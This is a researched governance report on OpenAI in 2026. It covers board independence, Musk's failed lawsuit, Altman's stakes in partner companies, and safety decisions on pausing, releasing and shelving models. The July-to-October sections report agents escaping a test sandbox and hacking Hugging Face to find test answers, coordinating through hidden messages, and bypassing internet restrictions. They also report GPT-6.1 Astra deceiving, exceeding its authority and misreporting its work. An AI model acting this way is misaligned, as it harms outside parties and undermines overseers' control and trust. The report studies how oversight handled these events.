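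OpenAI's page calls all the Foundation's directors except Altman independent. None of the others is an employee, so they pass the first half of the test. Not For Private Gain disputed that they pass the second half, arguing that most directors were "entangled with OpenAI's business" as customers or through other interests in the industry. It classed the company as potentially noncompliant. Vélez and Vince run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers. Other directors' financial interests became public during Musk's lawsuit.

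A customer's interests can differ from an investor's. A bank that uses OpenAI's models wants them to be cheap and capable, but also reliable and secure, so Vince might favor a delay to fix a security flaw. But he could also be reluctant to offend the executives who supply his bank. To address this problem, stock exchanges limit how much money may pass between a listed company and an independent director's employer, but Paragraph 15 sets no such limit.

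The definition of independence affects more than the head count, because paragraph 16 reserves three company committees for independent directors: Audit & Risk, Compensation, and Nominating & Governance. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that these committees existed. At least the audit committee probably does, since Shopifreaks' *OpenAI adds Nubank CEO David Vélez and BNY Mellon CEO Robin Vince* (2026) reported in July that Vince was joining it. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish the committees' members and the standard the board uses to judge independence.

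Bonta would have difficulty challenging a board judgment he disagreed with, because the agreement leaves such judgments to the company's directors. He would probably have to show that the directors had not made the judgment honestly or had never made it at all.

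## Spring 2026: Musk's lawsuit and Altman's outside business interests

In 2026 Elon Musk asked a federal court in Oakland to remove Altman from OpenAI's leadership and undo the recapitalization. He lost on 18 May because he had sued too late. The trial also made public a list of Altman's stakes, worth more than $2 billion in total, in companies that do business with OpenAI.

### A claim filed too late

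Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, and the trial began on 28 April 2026. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of breach of charitable trust (diverting a charity from the purpose its donors gave money for) and unjust enrichment (keeping gains that in fairness were not theirs). He accused Microsoft of aiding the breach by investing in OpenAI.

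Musk wanted the court to remove both men from their positions and reverse the for-profit conversion. Reports differ on the damages he sought. The figure is about $130 billion in Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, and as much as $134 billion in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* and $150 billion in CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The money would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit, not to Musk.

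OpenAI replied that Musk had supported a for-profit arm, had wanted to control it, and was now trying to damage a competitor of his company xAI. CBS News reported that Daniel Hemel, who teaches law at New York University, and Harvard's John Coates told the court that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit and that it had generated value for the nonprofit.

The nine jurors were advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had the final decision. The jurors first had to decide whether Musk had sued in time. California law allowed him three years for the charitable trust claim and two for unjust enrichment, and the two sides disputed when he had learned of the alleged wrong. Musk testified that he had believed Altman's reassurances until 2023, when Microsoft put $10 billion into the for-profit. OpenAI's lawyers said he had known of the for-profit plans since 2017 and had registered a company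 to serve as a for-profit version of OpenAI.

The jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had filed all his claims too late. Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted the finding, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, according to KUCB's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

Musk called this a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn such findings.

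Musk is right that nobody ruled on whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity, but the jury's finding was more than a "technicality." He had presented himself as a donor whom OpenAI's leaders kept uninformed, and the jury concluded that he had enough information to sue years earlier.

### What the verdict leaves to the attorneys general

The verdict did not settle whether a donor can enforce a charity's purpose. In 2025, Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claims Musk brought on the nonprofit's behalf, but the claims he brought as a donor reached a jury, so a large donor can apparently take such claims to trial in at least some cases.

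A filing deadline that starts when the plaintiff learns of the conduct disadvantages the few private people who might have a right to sue. Founders, major donors and directors usually learn early what a charity is doing, so their time runs out first. Members of the public may learn much later, but they usually have no right to sue.

The finding about what Musk knew does not bind California or Delaware, which were not parties to the case. Bonta also has more time to sue than Musk did, because section 12596 of California's Government Code gives the attorney general ten years to sue over a charitable trust. He could in principle challenge the nonprofit's 2019 transfer of assets until 2029, and would have longer to challenge any breach of the October 2025 commitments.

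The verdict also did not approve the recapitalization, which closed more than a year after Musk sued. Tom's Hardware wrote that the result removed the most prominent legal threat to the restructuring. That is fair for private lawsuits, but the verdict leaves enforcement even more dependent on the two attorneys general.

Musk's lawyers questioned Altman under oath, in public, about deals between OpenAI and companies he partly owned, which the states had not done. Bonta has the power to obtain the same evidence, but neither his agreement nor Delaware's commitments require OpenAI to publish it.

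### Nine companies on a list

On 12 May, Steven Molo, Musk's lead trial lawyer, showed the court a document listing Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The values below are as of 31 December 2025 and come from a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Sam Altman held over $2 billion in stakes in OpenAI partner firms*.

| Company | Business | Altman's stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
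| Helion Energy | Fusion power | $1.7 billion |
| Stripe | Financial software | $633 million |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-aging drugs | $258 million |
| Cerebras | AI chips | $3.2 million |
| Reddit | Social media | None; sold by the end of 2025 |
| Lattice, Humane, Software Applications and Formation Bio | Personnel software, AI devices, AI software and drug development | Values not reported |

The list shows that Altman held these interests. Musk's lawyers also alleged that Altman used his position at OpenAI to make them more valuable. Altman denied it, and no court has found that he did. The verdict does not clear him either, because the jury decided the case on the filing deadline.

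Altman's lack of direct equity in OpenAI makes these holdings more important. A chief executive with no shares has less to gain from rushing out a profitable product, but if he owns part of a supplier, he may gain more from a contract that helps the supplier than from one that saves OpenAI money. Ten state attorneys general made this argument in a letter to the SEC, the stock market regulator. They wrote that Altman's personal interests "have only limited alignment with OpenAI's financial performance", according to *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times.

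### Helion: recused from the decision

Helion, based in Washington state, is trying to build the world's first fusion power plant. Altman joined its board as chairman in 2015 and invested $375 million in 2021. By the time of the trial he owned about a third of the company, according to GeekWire. Helion has no revenue, and nobody has yet shown that fusion can produce power commercially.

Altman testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and vouched for it as a good deal. In 2024 the companies signed an agreement that gave OpenAI an opportunity to buy power in the future. Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. He knew of a second agreement, made in March 2026, but said he was not familiar with its details. He left Helion's board that month, as the companies explored a larger deal. By May 2026 OpenAI had not bought or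 received any power from Helion.

When Molo asked what the recusal had covered, Altman said "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". Under that definition, a recused chief executive can still propose and recommend a deal, as Altman had in 2022.

That is probably enough to satisfy the law. Delaware law generally protects a transaction in which a director or officer has an interest if disinterested directors who know the important facts approve it, or if it is fair to the corporation. OpenAI's own conflict policy may be stricter, but its details are not public. GeekWire's account of the testimony doesn't name the people who approved the 2024 agreement in Altman's place, so it is hard to tell how independent of him they were.

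Altman had also suggested that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited in a letter to him. Helion's private valuation was $5.4 billion. If Altman's stake was worth $1.65 billion at that valuation, it would have been worth about $10.5 billion on paper at the proposed valuation, a gain of nearly $9 billion, or about 18 times the amount OpenAI would have invested.

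He could not have turned that gain into cash easily, and the higher price might have been justified. But a disinterested director would want to know why OpenAI should pay it, and OpenAI's staff, who work for Altman, would have to do much of the analysis. The Journal reported that the proposal unnerved some of them, who avoided an internal chat channel about it because they feared their messages might end up in court. Keeping Altman out of the final vote does little to solve this problem, because his subordinates already know what he wants.

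OpenAI has a reasonable case for dealing with Helion. It needs enormous amounts of electricity, and Microsoft has also taken the technology seriously enough to agree to buy power from Helion's first commercial plant, starting in 2028. This supports an agreement to buy power more than an investment at $35 billion. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, testified that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his outside interests. A Helion spokesperson said Altman had recused himself from a potential deal and left Helion's board so that the companies could explore working together.

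Full recusal from matters involving Helion would also deprive OpenAI of its chief executive's judgment on part of one of his main tasks. Altman testified that he spends "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power. Selling his Helion stake would be a cleaner solution, but neither state required it.

Altman called his role in the Reddit deal "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal", which stretches the term further because he took part in the negotiations. OpenAI agreed to the content partnership, reportedly worth $200 million, in May 2024. Altman's stake in Reddit was worth more than $600 million on the day the company went public earlier that year. Molo said Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations. Altman said the deal grew out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he knew the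 most about it. He said other people were in the room and the board was to approve the final terms.

The board's approval may well have made the deal lawful. But someone who negotiates a deal has not recused himself from it in the ordinary sense, and the directors could judge only the terms he brought them.

### Cerebras: three holders and a large contract

Altman had much less at stake in Cerebras, a chipmaker in which he held $3.2 million. Reuters put OpenAI's computing contract with the company at $10 billion. The *OpenAI Report Card*, from an advocacy group, puts it at $20 billion and dates the signing to about two months after the California agreement. Reuters is the more neutral source, though the two figures may count different commitments.

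The *Report Card* says that Brockman and Adam D'Angelo, a director, also held Cerebras shares. Brockman testified that he had owned his when OpenAI was planning to spend heavily on Cerebras chips. He had also argued for acquiring Cerebras or merging with it, according to The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties*. Asked about the conflict, he said he had disclosed the investment to colleagues, though not directly to Musk.

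Even if Altman and D'Angelo recused themselves, the five other directors OpenAI Group had at the end of 2025 could have approved the contract. Their approval would have been enough under Delaware law if they knew about the holdings and had none of their own. Reuters reported that Molo questioned Altman about the contract, but it did not report who had approved it or whether anyone had recused himself.

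Some evidence suggests that the contract was good for OpenAI. Weinberg reported in *OpenAI Is Making Billions Just by Promising to Buy From Suppliers* that when Cerebras went public, OpenAI stood to receive a windfall that could eventually exceed $5 billion. A gain that large makes it hard to describe the deal as a favor to Altman, whose stake was $3.2 million. But it also suggests that a promise from OpenAI to buy from a supplier can greatly increase the value of the supplier's shares, including any that OpenAI's leaders own, so the size of Brockman's and D'Angelo's holdings matters more here than the size of Altman's.

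D'Angelo's holding in Cerebras also matters because he sits on the Safety and Security Committee. A safety delay that reduced OpenAI's demand for chips could hurt Cerebras. The effect on any one decision would probably be small, but outsiders can't judge it without knowing how much he owns.

Taylor also has a business connection to OpenAI. Sierra, the software company he co-founded and runs, is an OpenAI "Frontier Partner", according to the *Report Card*. This doesn't make his testimony about Altman untrue, but the board had to decide whether its most prominent witness to Altman's openness about conflicts had a conflict of interest.

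Brockman's ties to Altman go beyond OpenAI. In 2017 Altman gave Brockman a share of his family office, the firm that manages Altman's personal wealth, then worth $10 million. The head of Musk's own family office wrote at the time that Brockman would have "a greater allegiance to Sam" as a result. When Musk's lawyers asked Brockman about his loyalty to Altman, he answered, "I don't know I would say it quite like that." As OpenAI's president, Brockman is one of the few executives senior enough to challenge Altman over a deal.

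### What California's agreement requires

Paragraph 16 of the California Attorney General's agreement requires OpenAI to have "robust corporate governance guidelines and conflict of interest policies". The same paragraph creates the company's three committees of independent directors, including Audit & Risk.

The paragraph describes the policies only as "robust." It does not forbid executives from owning shares in suppliers, limit such holdings or require an independent committee to approve a deal in which an executive has an interest. It does not assign conflicts to any of the three committees, though an audit committee would normally handle them. It also does not require OpenAI to publish the policies or the committees' decisions.

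The company's directors judge one another's independence, so they could decide that a colleague who owns shares in a supplier is still independent and appoint him to the committee that reviews the supplier's contract. Delaware's published list of commitments contains nothing on conflicts of interest, although Jennings's full statement probably includes a provision like paragraph 16.

Some of this was already in place after Altman's return in 2023, when the new board created an audit committee to examine possible conflicts involving him and other officers. The committee's findings were never disclosed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* (2026). Paragraph 16 turned an existing safeguard into a promise that Bonta can enforce, but let the board decide how strict the safeguard should be.

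A later board might also be able to loosen the policies without the Foundation's consent. The Foundation's approval right under paragraph 7 covers the Corporate Governance Guidelines, but paragraph 16 mentions guidelines and conflict policies separately. If OpenAI keeps its conflict rules in a separate document, the approval right may not cover them.

No public record appears to show an OpenAI committee rejecting a transaction or changing its terms because of a conflict. The testimony describes procedure, such as who stayed out of a decision and who approved the final terms. The committees may have done more in private, since a chief executive who hears that a committee dislikes his proposal will usually withdraw it before a vote, and companies rarely announce deals they turned down. Bonta could use one of his quarterly meetings with the company to ask for a list of every transaction in which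 a director or senior executive had an interest, and who approved it.

The mission-only rule will rarely help here, because the price of electricity or chips is not usually a safety issue. But an unfair deal with Helion would hurt stockholders as well as the mission, so Microsoft and SoftBank have a financial reason to object. Investors may restrain Altman on such deals more effectively than the charity does.

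### Congress and the SEC

Two groups of Republican officials took up the conflicts during the trial. On 8 May James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman that the committee was investigating whether nonprofits' money was inflating the value of companies in which their executives held interests. He asked for a briefing from OpenAI's chief legal officer or another responsible official, and for all documents since 2015 about the audit committee and OpenAI's conflict policies. The deadline was 22 May. The letter was not a subpoena and did not ask Altman to testify.

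Comer had good reason to ask about the audit committee, since its work was secret. His theory about donated funds fits OpenAI less well, because most of the money the company could spend on Helion came from investors and customers, not donors. A bad investment would still hurt the charity, mainly by reducing the value of its shares.

There is no public sign that the inquiry has led to a hearing, a subpoena or a report. Comer had supported Musk's work for the federal government the year before, so OpenAI's defenders had reason to see the letter as help for Musk.

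The ten state attorneys general wrote to SEC chair Paul Atkins on 12 May, the day of Altman's testimony. Austin Knudsen of Montana led the group. The other members came from Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Nebraska, Oklahoma and West Virginia, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. Neither Bonta nor Jennings signed the letter.

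The ten officials wrote on behalf of investors, not the charity's beneficiaries. They expected OpenAI to enter stock indexes soon after a public offering, which would make state pension funds "forced buyers" of its shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing" and asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings closely. They also wanted details about his 2023 dismissal and any controls on his conflicts of interest. The SEC declined to comment.

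The SEC can make OpenAI describe its deal with Helion to investors, but it cannot stop the two companies from doing business. SEC rules generally require a company going public to disclose transactions above $120,000 in which a director or executive officer has a material interest, along with its policy for reviewing them. OpenAI's prospectus could therefore reveal more about its conflict rules than the California agreement does.

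The prospectus might not cover everything on Molo's list. The rules generally exempt a transaction if the only link is that the company's directors and officers together own less than 10% of the other business. Altman's third of Helion is far above that limit. His stake in Cerebras is far below it, so the prospectus might omit the Cerebras contract unless other OpenAI directors and officers have very large stakes in Cerebras or OpenAI chooses to disclose the contract.

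In June, OpenAI announced a confidential filing for an IPO. In *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, Chang (2026) expected the filing to bring closer scrutiny of these transactions. Altman then delayed the offering until OpenAI could "make confident safety decisions", according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026). The delay also postponed the first public disclosure of his conflicts that federal securities law would require from OpenAI.

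## July to October 2026: who decided to pause, release and withhold models

Between July and the end of September 2026, OpenAI paused training twice, restarted its largest training run, released a model that it rated capable of serious cyberattacks, and shelved that model's successor. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had the authority to block the release of either model and arguably to order the pauses. These decisions test whether the committee constrains Altman and his managers or mostly hears about decisions they have already made.

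### An attack by a model nobody planned to release

In July OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It ran the test without the safeguards that protect its products, to see the most the models could do. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves with software tools. Some got out of their isolated test environment and reached the internet. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

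Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before either company knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day. OpenAI (2026) described the more capable of the two models involved as an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release.

The committee's clearest power is to halt a release, which did not apply here because no model was being released. A research prototype might never reach the "final review" that Kolter had mentioned in his testimony. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a similar gap. It covers internal deployment only when a model might get around human oversight, and a test is arguably not a deployment at all. The committee could have intervened in ExploitGym only through its authority over "development", which the California agreement mentions but does not explain.

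OpenAI had several chances to stop the test before the attack. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged similar activity on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. After the agents caused an outage on 4 July, the security team rebuilt the affected system and testing resumed.

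In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI conceded that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The committee gets most of its information from the company's leaders, so it probably knew no more than they did. OpenAI has indicated who made only a few of that summer's decisions. One was the decision on 27 June to carry on, which was made by whoever was on duty.

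### What OpenAI told the committee after the attack

On 21 July OpenAI wrote that it was reviewing the incident "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". It said it had imposed strict controls on its research systems, which slowed research, and was regularly briefing the committee "on these controls and their impact". A week later it promised to take the finished review to the committee and to the company's Safety Advisory Group.

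These briefings suggest that the committee's scope extends beyond releases, the subject of its best-known power. OpenAI briefed it on a problem with internal testing that involved a model the company would never sell, which would make it harder for OpenAI to argue later that such tests are outside the committee's scope. But the briefings don't show that the committee chose the controls or could lift them, and OpenAI described the controls as something it was already implementing.

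In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that its "established safety governance processes" had covered the investigation and the repairs. It described the committee's job as "independent Board-level oversight" and did not mention anything the committee had asked for, changed or rejected. The committee's proceedings are confidential, so it may have done all three.

OpenAI asked two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyze only the agents' behavior from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings of May and June, the decision to keep testing, and everything management and the committee did after 20 July. The two organizations wrote 91 pages about the agents' behavior, but their assignment did not cover how OpenAI supervised the agents.

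### Five decisions in six weeks

| Decision | Announcement | Who announced it | Reason OpenAI gave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-week pause in some training | 18 August | Altman, Pachocki and a company post | The Hugging Face attack and the abilities of a new model, Astra |
| Restart of the largest run, on 28 August | 1 September | Company post | New safety and security requirements were in place |
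| Release of GPT-6 Astra | 1 September | Company post | Safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough |
| Halt to work in which top models use tools | By 25 September | Company report | An agent had evaded internet restrictions |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems | The model exceeded its authority and misreported its work |

Everyone named in the table works for the company. Companies usually announce decisions through their executives even when the board made them, so the details of each decision are better evidence of who was in charge.

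### The pause announced on 18 August

The pause affected reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Altman announced on X that OpenAI had "paused some frontier RL training" to meet its standards for alignment, security and monitoring, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, briefed reporters. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that it was the first time OpenAI had paused part of its AI development over safety.

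OpenAI said in the accompanying post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that the pause had lasted two weeks and applied to its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned RL run was still on hold. The post does not identify the person who decided on the pause and does not mention the committee.

The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to "OpenAI leadership", according to the technical report. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone he designated made the final decisions, subject to board review. If OpenAI followed that procedure in August, Altman or his delegate ordered the pause.

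He may not have had much choice under OpenAI's own rules. Forlini pointed out that the framework committed the company to pausing development of a model that reached Critical, the highest risk rating, until it had worked out further safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that rating for Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company also paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

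The RL pause appears to have begun before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August. On 18 August, OpenAI described the two-week pause as if it were over and, if so, it must have started by 4 August. The attack on Hugging Face, or early test results, therefore probably prompted the pause. The commitment to stop at the Critical level is a better explanation for the later restrictions than for the pause.

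OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the pause, and its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. A company that only wanted good publicity could have gotten it with less disruption. These sacrifices show that someone took the problem seriously, but management could have done so without the committee.

Several people who might have informed the committee had also left. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) listed the recent departures of Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and of Joshua Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, who had both led safety work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which assessed severe risks. OpenAI denied this and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement reported to Jain, according to ETV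 Bharat. Even by OpenAI's account, assessments in these fields now reach the committee through a chain of managers ending with Altman.

### A duty to stop, given to the staff on call

OpenAI also changed who can stop a dangerous run in an emergency. Its monitoring system now pages the safety, security and research teams about the most serious alerts. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

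On 27 June, on-call staff could let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that nothing was wrong. Staff also don't need Altman's permission, so the rule limits him a little in practice, although he could presumably change it.

The committee could not do this job, since its members are part-time directors who cannot meet within half an hour. It could, however, decide who may restart a run, or insist on hearing about every serious alert. In its technical report, OpenAI promises clearer "decision rights" for pausing work and approving its restoration, but none of the four changes it lists for incident response gives the committee a specific role. Without one, the committee will still depend on executives to tell it which alerts were important.

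### The restart of 28 August

A restart tests oversight better than a pause, because the company wants to resume and someone has to decide whether it may. On 18 August OpenAI said it would not continue its largest run until it had validated its safeguards and had more evidence of alignment. The run was still on hold on 26 August and resumed on 28 August.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, says that the run restarted after "new safety and security requirements were put in place". OpenAI kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. It did not name the person who judged the new requirements sufficient or mention any review by the committee.

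On 26 August OpenAI had written that it was still working on clearer rules for who could stop a run "or approve restarting it". Those rules are for emergencies, and OpenAI may have had a separate procedure for restarting a run after a planned pause. *Path to Astra* does not describe one, though it would have been a good place to do so.

The evidence in the post also doesn't support the restart very well, because OpenAI reported tests of Astra, a finished or nearly finished model, while the restarted run was meant to produce future versions of it. Good behavior by one model gives some reason for optimism about its successor, but reinforcement learning can change a model's behavior. OpenAI's investigation found that cheating had increased over training runs that contributed to the Hugging Face attack.

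### The release of GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

In the same post, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person directing each step. OpenAI still planned to release it soon, and released it in September.

OpenAI argued that the safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to justify releasing Astra, whether the harm came from malicious users or from the model acting on its own. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face attack. In simulated runs without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding security systems 56% of the time, while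 Astra never did.

In the first result, Astra still did not refuse about one forbidden request in twelve. The second result is impressive, but OpenAI designed the test after studying that attack, so the result is weaker evidence about dangers nobody has seen yet. OpenAI also relied on other safeguards, including classifiers (programs that detect misuse) and monitors that can stop unauthorized activity. It limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

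The committee's authority is least disputed at this stage. If it regularly reviews models before release, as Kolter's testimony suggested, it probably reviewed the first one at the Critical level. It can also require safeguards like the restriction on cyber features, but *Path to Astra* presents that restriction as the company's plan. The committee might have demanded it, approved it without changes, or learned of it from a briefing.

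Withholding some features also lets a company sell the rest of the model. OpenAI had commercial reasons to prefer that to a longer delay, so the restriction alone does not indicate that anyone overruled management.

### The halt in late September

About four weeks after the restart, OpenAI announced a temporary stop to training in which its most capable models use outside tools, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the halt also covered evaluation and other use of those models with tools. In that respect it was broader than August's two-week pause, which had covered only RL training.

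News agencies disagreed about what caused the halt. The Press Trust of India traced it to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), linked it to incidents over the summer involving US government websites. Both accounts could be true if a fairly small breach persuaded OpenAI to act on a larger problem it already knew about.

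On either account, the safeguards that OpenAI judged adequate in August were inadequate for some of its work a month later. The committee shared that misjudgment if it approved the August restart, and missed an important decision if it did not review it. OpenAI did detect the agent's activity and stop the affected run, which is an improvement on July.

The Associated Press also reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The company therefore decides when the safeguards are sufficient, unless the committee uses its right to approve safety actions to set the conditions. Christiano had joined the committee earlier that month, but the timing alone does not show that he influenced the halt.

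### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October and add it to ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately report what it had done. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model also went beyond its assigned tasks without asking.

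Jain said of the decision, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," and added that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and communicating with users. Free Press Journal reported that the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations.

Of the five decisions, this one most resembles the committee using its power to halt a release. But none of these reports mentions an objection from the committee, and Jain spoke as a manager applying the company's own standard. Management could have decided that an unreliable model was a bad product, since a coding agent that misreports its work annoys customers as well as worrying safety researchers.

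Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra a day before its developers' conference was embarrassing for OpenAI, but it was less of a sacrifice than withholding GPT-6 Astra would have been, because OpenAI had other new models to sell. It had introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before and said more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

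Jain said that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company too, but that "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar". A lower bar for internal work makes some sense, since researchers have to study models that aren't ready for the public. But a model that tends to exceed its authority can also do harm during internal testing, which is where the Hugging Face attack came from. The announcement settled whether customers would get GPT-6.1 Astra, but the reports do not establish how far OpenAI's own staff could keep using it.

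### Oversight, or restraint under pressure

The evidence that oversight worked includes OpenAI's decisions to slow profitable work, honor a written commitment about Critical models, and withhold a model that failed its tests. OpenAI also briefed the committee from the first days of the public response. Kolter had already testified in May that two delays were made at the committee's request. Since the committee works in private, its absence from an announcement is weak evidence that it did nothing.

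The committee might also have had influence without giving an order. Executives who expect it to block a model have a reason to withdraw the model first, which would look to the public like management's decision. This could explain what happened with GPT-6.1 Astra, but it is hard to test because the record would also show no orders if management ignored the committee.

The other explanation is that outside pressure led management to restrain itself. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack publicly when OpenAI connected it to its own models. Several prominent safety researchers then signed a public letter calling for coordinated pacing of AI development, and Forlini noticed that OpenAI used the word "pacing" when it announced the August pause. Members of Congress were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its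 new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). An executive under this pressure had reason to be cautious even without instructions from a nonprofit committee.

Pressure probably does not explain everything. On 20 July, the day before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described an earlier pause. OpenAI had stopped internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing unexpected failures, and restored limited access after adding safeguards. Management evidently sometimes stops work because it dislikes what a model is doing. That is to its credit, but it can also choose to resume the work.

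Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, called the August pause a positive sign. She argued that developers need to give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, Axios reported. A voluntary pause and a required one may look the same to OpenAI's users, but they are very different for the Foundation, because only a required pause needs somebody with the power to impose it on the company.

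The public evidence slightly favors the explanation that management restrained itself. Executives announced decisions, a policy gives them the final word, and outside events gave them reasons to be careful. The accounts describe the committee receiving briefings and overseeing a review, which is good evidence that it was informed, but they contain no evidence that it changed a decision.

A recorded order that management opposed would distinguish between the two explanations. If the committee had refused to let the large run restart on the date Altman wanted, or had required the limits on Astra's cyber features over his objection, its authority would have constrained him. An order that management welcomed would be much weaker evidence of that. The restart and the Astra release are better places to look for such constraint than the pauses, because the company wanted to go ahead in both cases.

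More routine records, such as minutes, would also help. If they showed that the committee asked for the August pause before executives proposed it, or set conditions for the restart that executives had not offered, the committee would deserve some of the credit. If they showed that members first heard of the restart after 28 August, that would suggest the committee was told of the decision but had little part in it. Bonta's office could ask for those dates at a quarterly meeting without requesting technical secrets.

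## September to December 2026: California investigates and sues

In September 2026 California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and at the end of the month he subpoenaed OpenAI for information. On 16 November he sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. It was the first lawsuit by a state over cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Bonta sued under consumer protection and nuisance laws that apply to any business, which he could have used even without his 2025 agreement with OpenAI.

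The subpoena covered the attack and other cybersecurity incidents and risks, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The announcement lists much of Bonta's other work on AI, including an investigation into sexual images made with xAI's Grok, but does not mention his agreement with OpenAI or the company's charitable mission. OpenAI said it looked forward to giving his office information about the incident, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

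### Unfair competition and public nuisance

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two statutes on its cover, including section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code. That section begins the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, so the state does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. The state claims that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

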